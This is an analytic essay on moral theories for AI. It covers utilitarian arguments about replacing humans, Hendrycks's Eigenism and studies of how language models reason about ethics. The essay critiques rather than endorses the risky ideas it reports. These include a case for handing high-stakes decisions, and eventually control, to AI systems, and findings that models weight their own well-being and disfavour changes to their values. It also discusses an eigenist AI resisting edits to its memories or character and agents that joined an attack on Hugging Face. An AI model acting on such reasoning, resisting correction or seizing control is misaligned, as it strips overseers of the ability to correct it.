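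In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, notes that ranking one possible world above another doesn't imply that anyone should replace the second with the first. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can use this distinction to reject replacement, but an act utilitarian can't once the figures include the deaths, as they do in the table.

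Consequentialism in general does not imply this. A consequentialist can rank outcomes by average welfare, by the welfare of existing people, or by a list of goods that includes the survival of humanity. Even Hendrycks's Eigenism, which the essay recommends in place of utilitarianism, is a form of consequentialism, because it holds that each agent should maximise a weighted sum of welfare. So the objection is to maximising the impartial total, not to judging acts by their results.

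One participant in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion that credits the essay to Hendrycks, complains that the essay rejects impartiality merely because people dislike its conclusions. Slave owners would have disliked them too. Someone who uses reflective equilibrium can still count a conclusion that seems wrong as evidence against the total view. But humans, like slave owners, have a stake in the answer, so they should trust their judgement that killing ten billion people is wrong more than their judgement that humans deserve more resources than anyone else.

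### Why a utilitarian might keep humans

Utilitarians can reply that they would be foolish to replace humans in practice, because nobody knows whether digital minds would be happy. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that they would enjoy the 90,000 billion units in the table, a 20 per cent chance that they would be equally miserable, and a 50 per cent chance that they would feel nothing. Replacing humans now has an expected total of:

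0.3 × 90,000 − 0.2 × 90,000 = 9,000 billion

That is more than the 800 billion of the human world. But if people find out the truth first, and create the minds only if they will be happy, the expected total is at least 0.3 × 90,000 = 27,000 billion, minus whatever welfare is lost through the delay. A total utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to wait until somebody settles the question, since people can still create digital minds later but cannot reverse extinction.

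Another reason to compromise is that trying to take everything from humans might start a war that destroys both sides. Under the 99.99 per cent compromise, a total utilitarian gives up only one ten-thousandth of the possible welfare, so the compromise is better if demanding everything would add more than a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything. However, this argument protects humans only while they are strong enough to resist. Shulman and Bostrom warn that theories based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right".

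People who doubt the total view might also reserve something for humans in case another view is correct. But if they weigh theories by multiplying each one's probability by the value at stake under it, the total view can outweigh the others even when they think it is probably false, because its stakes are so large. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that moral uncertainty supports setting aside at least some resources for existing humans.

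### Whether preferring human successors is utilitarian

Many utilitarians want to slow AI down because they think human extinction would destroy almost all future value. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would do that, but AI systems that killed or displaced humans might go on to build their own civilisation. If its members had welfare, a total utilitarian would have to count their welfare too.

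In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett considers whether total utilitarianism, concern for people alive now, or a wish to preserve the human species supports a long delay to make AI safer. He thinks only the last clearly does, and he does not find it compelling. If he is right, many people who defend delay on utilitarian grounds are relying on a preference for their own species.

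A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that the kind of beings someone creates may matter much more than the number. He expects other humans who reflect carefully to reach values similar to his own, and points out that many of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. This argument can support a preference for human successors on purely utilitarian grounds. If humans spent 5 per cent of their resources on creating happy lives and AI systems spent 1 per cent, the human future would contain about five times as much welfare. But the figures could be reversed, and nobody has good evidence about them.

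Concern for people alive now does not settle whether to delay AI either. Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the risk of AI killing all ten billion people from 2 to 1 per cent, saving 100 million lives on average. If AI could have prevented 300 million deaths from disease in that time, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. If waiting instead reduced the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, it would be worthwhile, because it would save 500 million lives on average, more than the 300 million lost to disease.

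Émile Torres, a critic of many of these ideas, addresses the moral question directly in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres had distinguished terminal extinction, in which humans die out, from final extinction, in which they die out and leave no successors. This distinction explains how two people can both say they oppose extinction and still disagree about replacement. Barnett's argument shows that, apart from the harm to those who die, total utilitarians have a strong objection only to final extinction.

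### What people in AI companies believe

In AI Frontiers' essay, the evidence about AI professionals is weaker than the philosophical argument. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, has estimated that about 10 per cent of them are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Both figures are his own estimates rather than survey results.

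The essay treats the 10 per cent as utilitarians, but someone could think AI morally superior because it was more honest or wiser, without adding up anyone's welfare. The estimates also cover AI professionals in general, so they cannot show that utilitarianism is more common among the leaders of AI companies. As evidence that it is, the essay cites marriages and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These connections are poor evidence of what people would sacrifice, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

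Statements by Anthropic staff in September 2026 suggest that some of them find the prospect alarming. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally the most concerned. The essay mainly warns about accepting some risk of extinction, which a person can do while still fearing it. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, but commercial competition could explain such a race without any moral theory.

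*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) criticises a wider group of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral priority to the distant future. It traces the goal of building general AI back through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when someone claims to know which kinds of being deserve to inherit the future, although an idea's history cannot show that it is false.

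In a hypothetical scenario from AI Frontiers' essay, the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarian employees respond by releasing AI systems able to take over. The essay describes utilitarian influence as an "insider threat" that the US government may one day need to block. Strict controls on who can release a model would stop these employees, as well as any who acted from greed or carelessness. Excluding people for their moral beliefs would not stop the greedy or careless ones, and it would punish utilitarians who had done nothing wrong.

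### Handing decisions to reflective machines

Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is the essay's best example of a utilitarian who would give up human control. He argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems could eventually be more virtuous, smarter and faster than humans, and should therefore make most high-stakes decisions. He wants systems that change their values in response to moral argument, because every past society made serious moral mistakes and ours probably does too.

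Adelstein thinks that even small errors in moral theory could waste most of the value of the future. Suppose a life has a welfare of 3. On the total view, creating it adds 3. On a critical-level view, which counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above some level, such as 5, creating it subtracts 2. Creating a trillion such lives would therefore be very good on the total view and very bad on the critical-level view. He suggests that if there is no moral truth to discover, AI systems should act like a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after reflection.

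He guesses that a future built on such a compromise would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best one, and that an unguided future would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. If the best future is worth 100, the unguided one is then worth less than 1. A handover with a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 95 per cent chance of nothing would be worth 5 and look like a good bet. AI Frontiers' essay warns against this kind of reasoning.

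Adelstein does not recommend that bet, and the essay leaves out his conditions. He would hand over control only to systems with strong evidence of alignment, good philosophical judgement, coherent preferences and a record of good decisions when less was at stake. Humans could keep the solar system, while AI systems decided how to use the rest of the universe. He also thinks the handover could happen gradually if states gave political rights to digital minds, which would then outvote humans. Expected value supports his caution, because if a century of testing raised the chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent, the expected value would rise from 5 to 50.

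Adelstein's conditions would be hard to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems reason better than the best humans, but he also wants systems that sometimes hold moral views no human holds. If a system concluded that humans should not keep the solar system, philosophers might be unable to tell whether it had discovered a truth or made a mistake. By then, people might also have no power to enforce the agreement. Adelstein replies that humans are unlikely to stay in charge over very long periods anyway, so we can only choose between kinds of handover. That may be true over millions of years, but it is a weak reason to give up control in this century.

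### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposes that agents weight each individual's welfare by how closely that individual is connected to them:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the welfare of individual i and cᵢ is that individual's connectedness to the agent. A utilitarian sets every c at 1, while an egoist sets it at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks wants something in between, and measures connectedness by how much the other individual carries of the information that makes up the agent's identity. When several individuals carry the same piece of information, they split the credit for it.

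Suppose Ana's identity consists of ten equally informative pieces. She alone carries five, she and her daughter share four, and a million people, including both of them, carry the last one. Ana's own weight is (5 + 4/2)/10, or about 0.7, and her daughter's is (4/2)/10, or about 0.2. The strangers share about 0.1, or one ten-millionth each. Ana therefore has much more reason to help her daughter than a stranger, as common sense suggests. But she also has twice as much reason to give her daughter a small benefit as to give the same benefit to all the strangers.

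In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Adelstein calculates that, on Hendrycks's estimates, a person should care roughly 360 billion times as much about herself as about a foreign stranger. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, but the example of Ana suggests that the problem lies in the method. Adelstein also objects that parents should help their children for the children's sake, and that they have no less reason to help a child who is unlike them. Hendrycks allows that connectedness need not be a matter of identity, so he could base it on family ties or friendship, but he would then need a new way to measure it.

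Dividing one being's moral weight among its identical copies lets Hendrycks explain why closing 999 of 1,000 identical programs loses almost nothing. But it also implies that if Bob is in agony, creating a million identical copies of him in the same agony leaves total welfare unchanged. Adelstein reasonably takes this as a decisive objection, since a million more beings are now suffering.

Eigenism may protect humans when humans apply it, because most people are more closely connected to other people than to machines. An AI system that applied it would start from its own connections. Suppose such a system gives a weight of 0.6 to itself, 0.39 to related models and 0.01 to all humans together. Suppose also that taking resources from humans would raise each related model's welfare by 2 and lower each human's welfare by 50. The models' gain counts for 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 and the humans' loss for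 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so under Eigenism the system should take the resources.

Hendrycks's answer is "identity engineering", giving AI systems long, distinctive histories with particular people so that human welfare becomes part of the systems' own interest. If this raised the weight of humans to 0.1, their loss would count for 5 and the system would leave the resources alone. But people who had never used such a system would share little of its history, so it would have little reason to care about them. Hendrycks also expects an eigenist system to accept most shutdowns, because related models would carry on, but to resist changes that erased its memories or altered its basic character. Operators would need to make those changes if the system's character had turned out badly.

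## The moral reasoning of current models and the choices of their developers

Developers have released language models before philosophers have agreed on a foundation for AI ethics. Researchers have looked for a common pattern in the reasons these models give and the outcomes they choose, but so far they have not found one that amounts to a moral theory. Current practice therefore does not seem to settle what the foundation should be.

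### Reasons in trolley problems

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which of two groups to save. Each group has one to five people, who vary in age, gender, fitness or social status. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen.

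The researchers read about 100 answers and listed 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people with the longest left to live, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Another language model then labelled the reasons in every answer, and its labels agreed well with human ones in a sample. The main measure was:

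gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

The average gap was 0.052 when models reasoned before choosing (about 53 per cent consequentialist reasons) and 0.230 when they chose first and explained afterwards (about 61.5 per cent). Samway and colleagues conclude that models favour deontological reasons before a decision and consequentialist ones after it. The shift is clear, but the reasoning before a decision was almost evenly balanced on average, and very slightly consequentialist. That reasoning was mainly deontological in dilemmas about gender (−0.143) and mainly consequentialist in dilemmas about age (0.364).

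Reasoning first also changed the choices. When the groups differed in size, models saved 79 per cent of the possible extra lives when they reasoned first and 64 per cent when they chose first. So when models reasoned first, their reasoning was more deontological but their choices were more utilitarian.

The labels probably explain part of this. Models that often appealed to equality, which the researchers class as deontological, tended to save the larger group. But utilitarians also believe that every life counts equally, which is why they think five lives outweigh one. Conversely, the researchers class "past contribution" as consequentialist, although saving a woman now cannot change what she has already contributed, and rewarding her for it is closer to a judgement about what she deserves. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory.

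Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the difference was greater in more capable models. Samway and colleagues think this shows that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, but a single theory could produce the same pattern. A utilitarian choosing between two men and two women cannot appeal to the number of lives, and may say only that both groups matter equally. If the choice is between one man and five women, she will mention the numbers.

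If a model refused to choose or used the wrong format, the researchers asked again, up to ten times. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average. But someone might refuse on principle, because they think nobody should rank people by age or occupation. If a model refused at first and then chose, the results include only its later answer.

### Consistency within one theory

A model that followed a moral theory should apply it the same way when a question is reworded. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with three small models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They wrote four scenarios, including one in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child says he is at the shop. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three suggesting deontological reasoning, three utilitarian reasoning and three virtue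 ethics. This produced 36 prompts and, across the three models, 108 answers.

With the help of a language model, the researchers translated each answer into statements of modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. They then compared the three answers in each set, two at a time, and counted the pairs that conflicted:

| Reasoning the prompts suggested | Conflicting pairs | Share |
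|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |

Nokhiz and colleagues report averages of 22 per cent for utilitarianism and 13.75 per cent for virtue ethics, but their results for the individual scenarios imply the lower figures in the table. They also emphasise a contradiction rate of 78 per cent, which comes from the worst case, the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where seven of the nine pairs were contradictory.

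Even the lower figures may exaggerate the inconsistency, because the prompts differ in more than wording. One of the dementia prompts describes lying as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end by asking whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" refers to lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. A thoughtful person might well stress different considerations in answering each.

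The translation into logic can also create conflicts. In a scenario about library funding, Llama called it "morally justifiable" to give resources to small branches, and later called the decision "morally correct". The researchers translated "morally correct" as an obligation, which conflicted with another answer in which Llama wrote that favouring busy branches could be justifiable too. If "morally correct" only meant "permissible", the answers would be compatible. The study is good evidence that framing affects what small models write about ethics, but weaker evidence that they contradict themselves.

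### Whether a utility function fits the choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set aside the reasons and looked only at choices. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers to fit the model's answers as well as possible:

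P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the difference between the outcomes into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have acquired value systems that nobody designed.

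Some of the values are disturbing. The fitted utilities for GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that the model's own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed greatly, though the researchers did not find that any model actively resisted such changes.

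None of this would make the models utilitarian. As Hibbard's argument showed, a utility function can express almost any consistent preferences, and a utilitarian could not value lives differently by nationality. The number of lives matters in the wrong way too. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fitted the utility of N lives very well:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, saving two people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. A utilitarian would consider the second improvement a thousand times as large, other things being equal.

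Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models' preferences are coherent. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, someone who would choose a treatment that eases a disease over a new museum should also choose a cure for that disease over the museum.

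They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed on a given outcome and alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Here p₁ is how often the model chose the least attractive version and p₇ how often it chose the most attractive one. The pass rates were:

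| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The medium-sized model was the most coherent of the three, so coherence did not simply increase with size. All three models were more coherent when they reasoned before answering.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps between the seven versions, a chance of about 8.5 per cent per step would be enough to explain why GPT-5.4 with reasoning passes only 58.6 per cent of the time (0.915⁶ ≈ 0.59). Its choices could therefore mostly move in the right direction and still fail the test about four times in ten. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a utility function predicts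 most choices, but it counts against treating the function as a reliable guide to untested cases.

According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' answers to questionnaires about values change with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) likewise reports that phrasing the same moral scenario in several ways reveals inconsistencies that do not show up with a single phrasing.

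An agent may also have to estimate its user's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical estimates, such as how much a person would pay for something, in examples about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because the estimates are of what a person wants, the result has little bearing on whether the models have values of their own. But it is a problem for preference utilitarians who hope that a model could supply the numbers for their calculations.

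### From stated preferences to conduct

A stable ranking of outcomes might still have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model ranked that outcome highly in half of the prompts and low in the other half.

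Three language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the prompt had promised. Excluding ties, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is not reliably different from chance. The models being tested were capable of better work, since what they produced when directly told to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done under the normal prompt. The promised outcome could also affect quality, as work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

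Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model in other situations. That is right about incentives, but a preference need not affect effort. A good translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The rankings could matter more when a model has to choose between the outcomes themselves. If the earlier hospital agent gave different weight to patients of different nationalities, it could discriminate in allocating beds even though no reward made it work harder.

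Most of these studies measure the judgements a model states in answer to a short question, but an agent may act differently over a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning, and most of them still took part. The hospital agent's views on runaway cars would likewise reveal little about whether it was honest. A better test would be to run it through 1,000 simulated nights on which a false report would bring more ventilators, and count the false reports.

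### What developers decide

Developers influence how models reason about ethics even when they are not trying to choose a moral theory. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after direct preference optimisation, which, like RLHF, trains a model on people's choices between answers. The gap between consequentialist and deontological reasons fell in the three larger models, from 0.26 to 0.15 in one case, so their reasons became more deontological. The gap rose slightly in the smallest model. Yet all four models became more likely to save the larger group.

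Models trained to reason at length before answering gave more consequentialist reasons than the most similar ordinary model in five of six pairs, and saved more lives in all six. Samway and colleagues suggest that this training may make models better at weighing numbers. If so, a developer who only wanted better answers in mathematics could end up with a more utilitarian model. This supports Roff's warning that researchers may adopt a moral theory without noticing.

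Mazeika and colleagues want developers to choose a model's values deliberately, by changing its utilities to match those of a chosen group. They tested this with a simulated citizens' assembly, using profiles sampled from US census data, and found that training a model on the assembly's preferences reduced the model's political bias. This is more representative than leaving the choice to a few engineers. But no actual citizens discussed the questions or agreed to the result, so the method lacks the active participation that Rousseau thought people needed to accept a collective decision.

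Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. Such documents need not follow a single moral theory. Suppose a developer tells the hospital agent never to file a false report, to give beds to the patients who would benefit most, and to be considerate towards frightened families. The first instruction is a fixed rule, the second requires the agent to weigh outcomes, and the third describes a character trait. A pluralist could accept all three, and so could a two-level utilitarian, who would justify the rule and the trait by their results.

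The instructions therefore do not reveal the developer's moral theory, and they would protect the agent's own interests only if the developer added something about those interests. They also describe what the developer wants, which may differ from what training has achieved. OpenAI's specification, for example, already ruled out the attack on Hugging Face.

### Trust in utilitarian advisers

The public may not want what developers choose. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about moral dilemmas and the advice that a human or an AI adviser gave. In some dilemmas, killing one person was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find the people hiding with it. In others,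 the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

People trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means, but not when it was a side effect. This roughly matched their own opinions, since 70 per cent favoured the utilitarian choice when the death was a side effect, compared with 42 per cent when it was a means.

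The second experiment, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect cases with cases about impartial help. In one, a man could give his savings to a charity that prevents malaria or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants again placed less trust in advisers who recommended the utilitarian option. The difference was 0.42 on a standardised scale, on which Myers and Everett regard about 0.3 as a small to medium effect.

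Much of this distrust was simply disagreement. Myers and Everett also calculated how much people preferred non-utilitarian advisers after allowing for whether they agreed with the advice:

| Experiment and type of case | Remaining preference for non-utilitarian advisers | Effect of agreeing with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, death as a means | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| First, death as a side effect | 0.09 | 0.48 |
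| Second, death as a means | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Second, impartial help | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.49 |

The remaining preference is small, and it disappears for impartial help. In the second experiment, people also penalised human advisers more than AI advisers for recommending that someone kill one person to save others. This may be because they expected machines to be utilitarian, since utilitarian advice surprised them less when it came from an AI.

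Other findings suggest that people's reactions depend on the case and on the adviser's role. Myers and Everett cite a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which people trusted utilitarian decision-makers more, whether human or machine, in a dilemma about a self-driving car. They also cite an experiment with 23,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Political leaders lost trust if they supported harming some people for the greater good, but gained it if they wanted to send medicine wherever it would help most. People might likewise accept impartiality from an agent that allocates hospital beds but dislike it in a personal assistant.

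PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes another recent experiment, in which participants attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot when the stakes were high, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. This finding does not contradict Myers and Everett, since people can see a machine as a moral agent without trusting it, but it makes a general aversion to utilitarian machines less likely.

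### Popularity, legitimacy and truth

Utilitarianism could be true even if everyone distrusted utilitarian machines. Large majorities have accepted slavery, and their agreement did not make it right. Someone using reflective equilibrium can treat widespread moral judgements as evidence, but only if there is reason to think those judgements are reliable. The first two experiments show which advisers people in Britain trust, but not whether that trust is justified.

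People may trust AI models for poor reasons. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett warn that people may assume a more intelligent machine is also more moral. More capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but largely because developers have worked hard on safety training. A company that cut back on this work could release a model that was just as intelligent but far less trustworthy.

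Popularity matters more for legitimacy, which concerns who may impose a decision on others. A philosopher needs no permission to defend an unpopular theory in a book, but a city that lets a machine allocate hospital beds by that theory uses power over people who may reject it. Even if the theory is correct, those people have a claim to hear the reasons and to take part in the decision. Popularity is still not enough, since a majority could approve of a system that violates a minority's rights. Surveys of human opinion also leave out programs, which are among those affected if they have interests.

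A consequentialist has a further reason to consider trust, because advice does no good if nobody follows it. Suppose a utilitarian adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100 but people follow it only 40 per cent of the time, while a less accurate one is right in 80 cases and people follow it 60 per cent of the time. If people are equally likely to follow good and bad advice, the first leads to 36 good decisions and the second to 48. The second also leads to more bad decisions, 12 against 4, so which adviser is better depends on how much harm the bad decisions do.

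A company that pursued trust for its own sake could make matters worse. In Myers and Everett's experiments, people trusted advisers far more when they agreed with the advice, so the easiest way to win a user's trust would be to repeat the user's opinion. Both utilitarians and deontologists would like such an adviser, but it would never help them notice a mistake.
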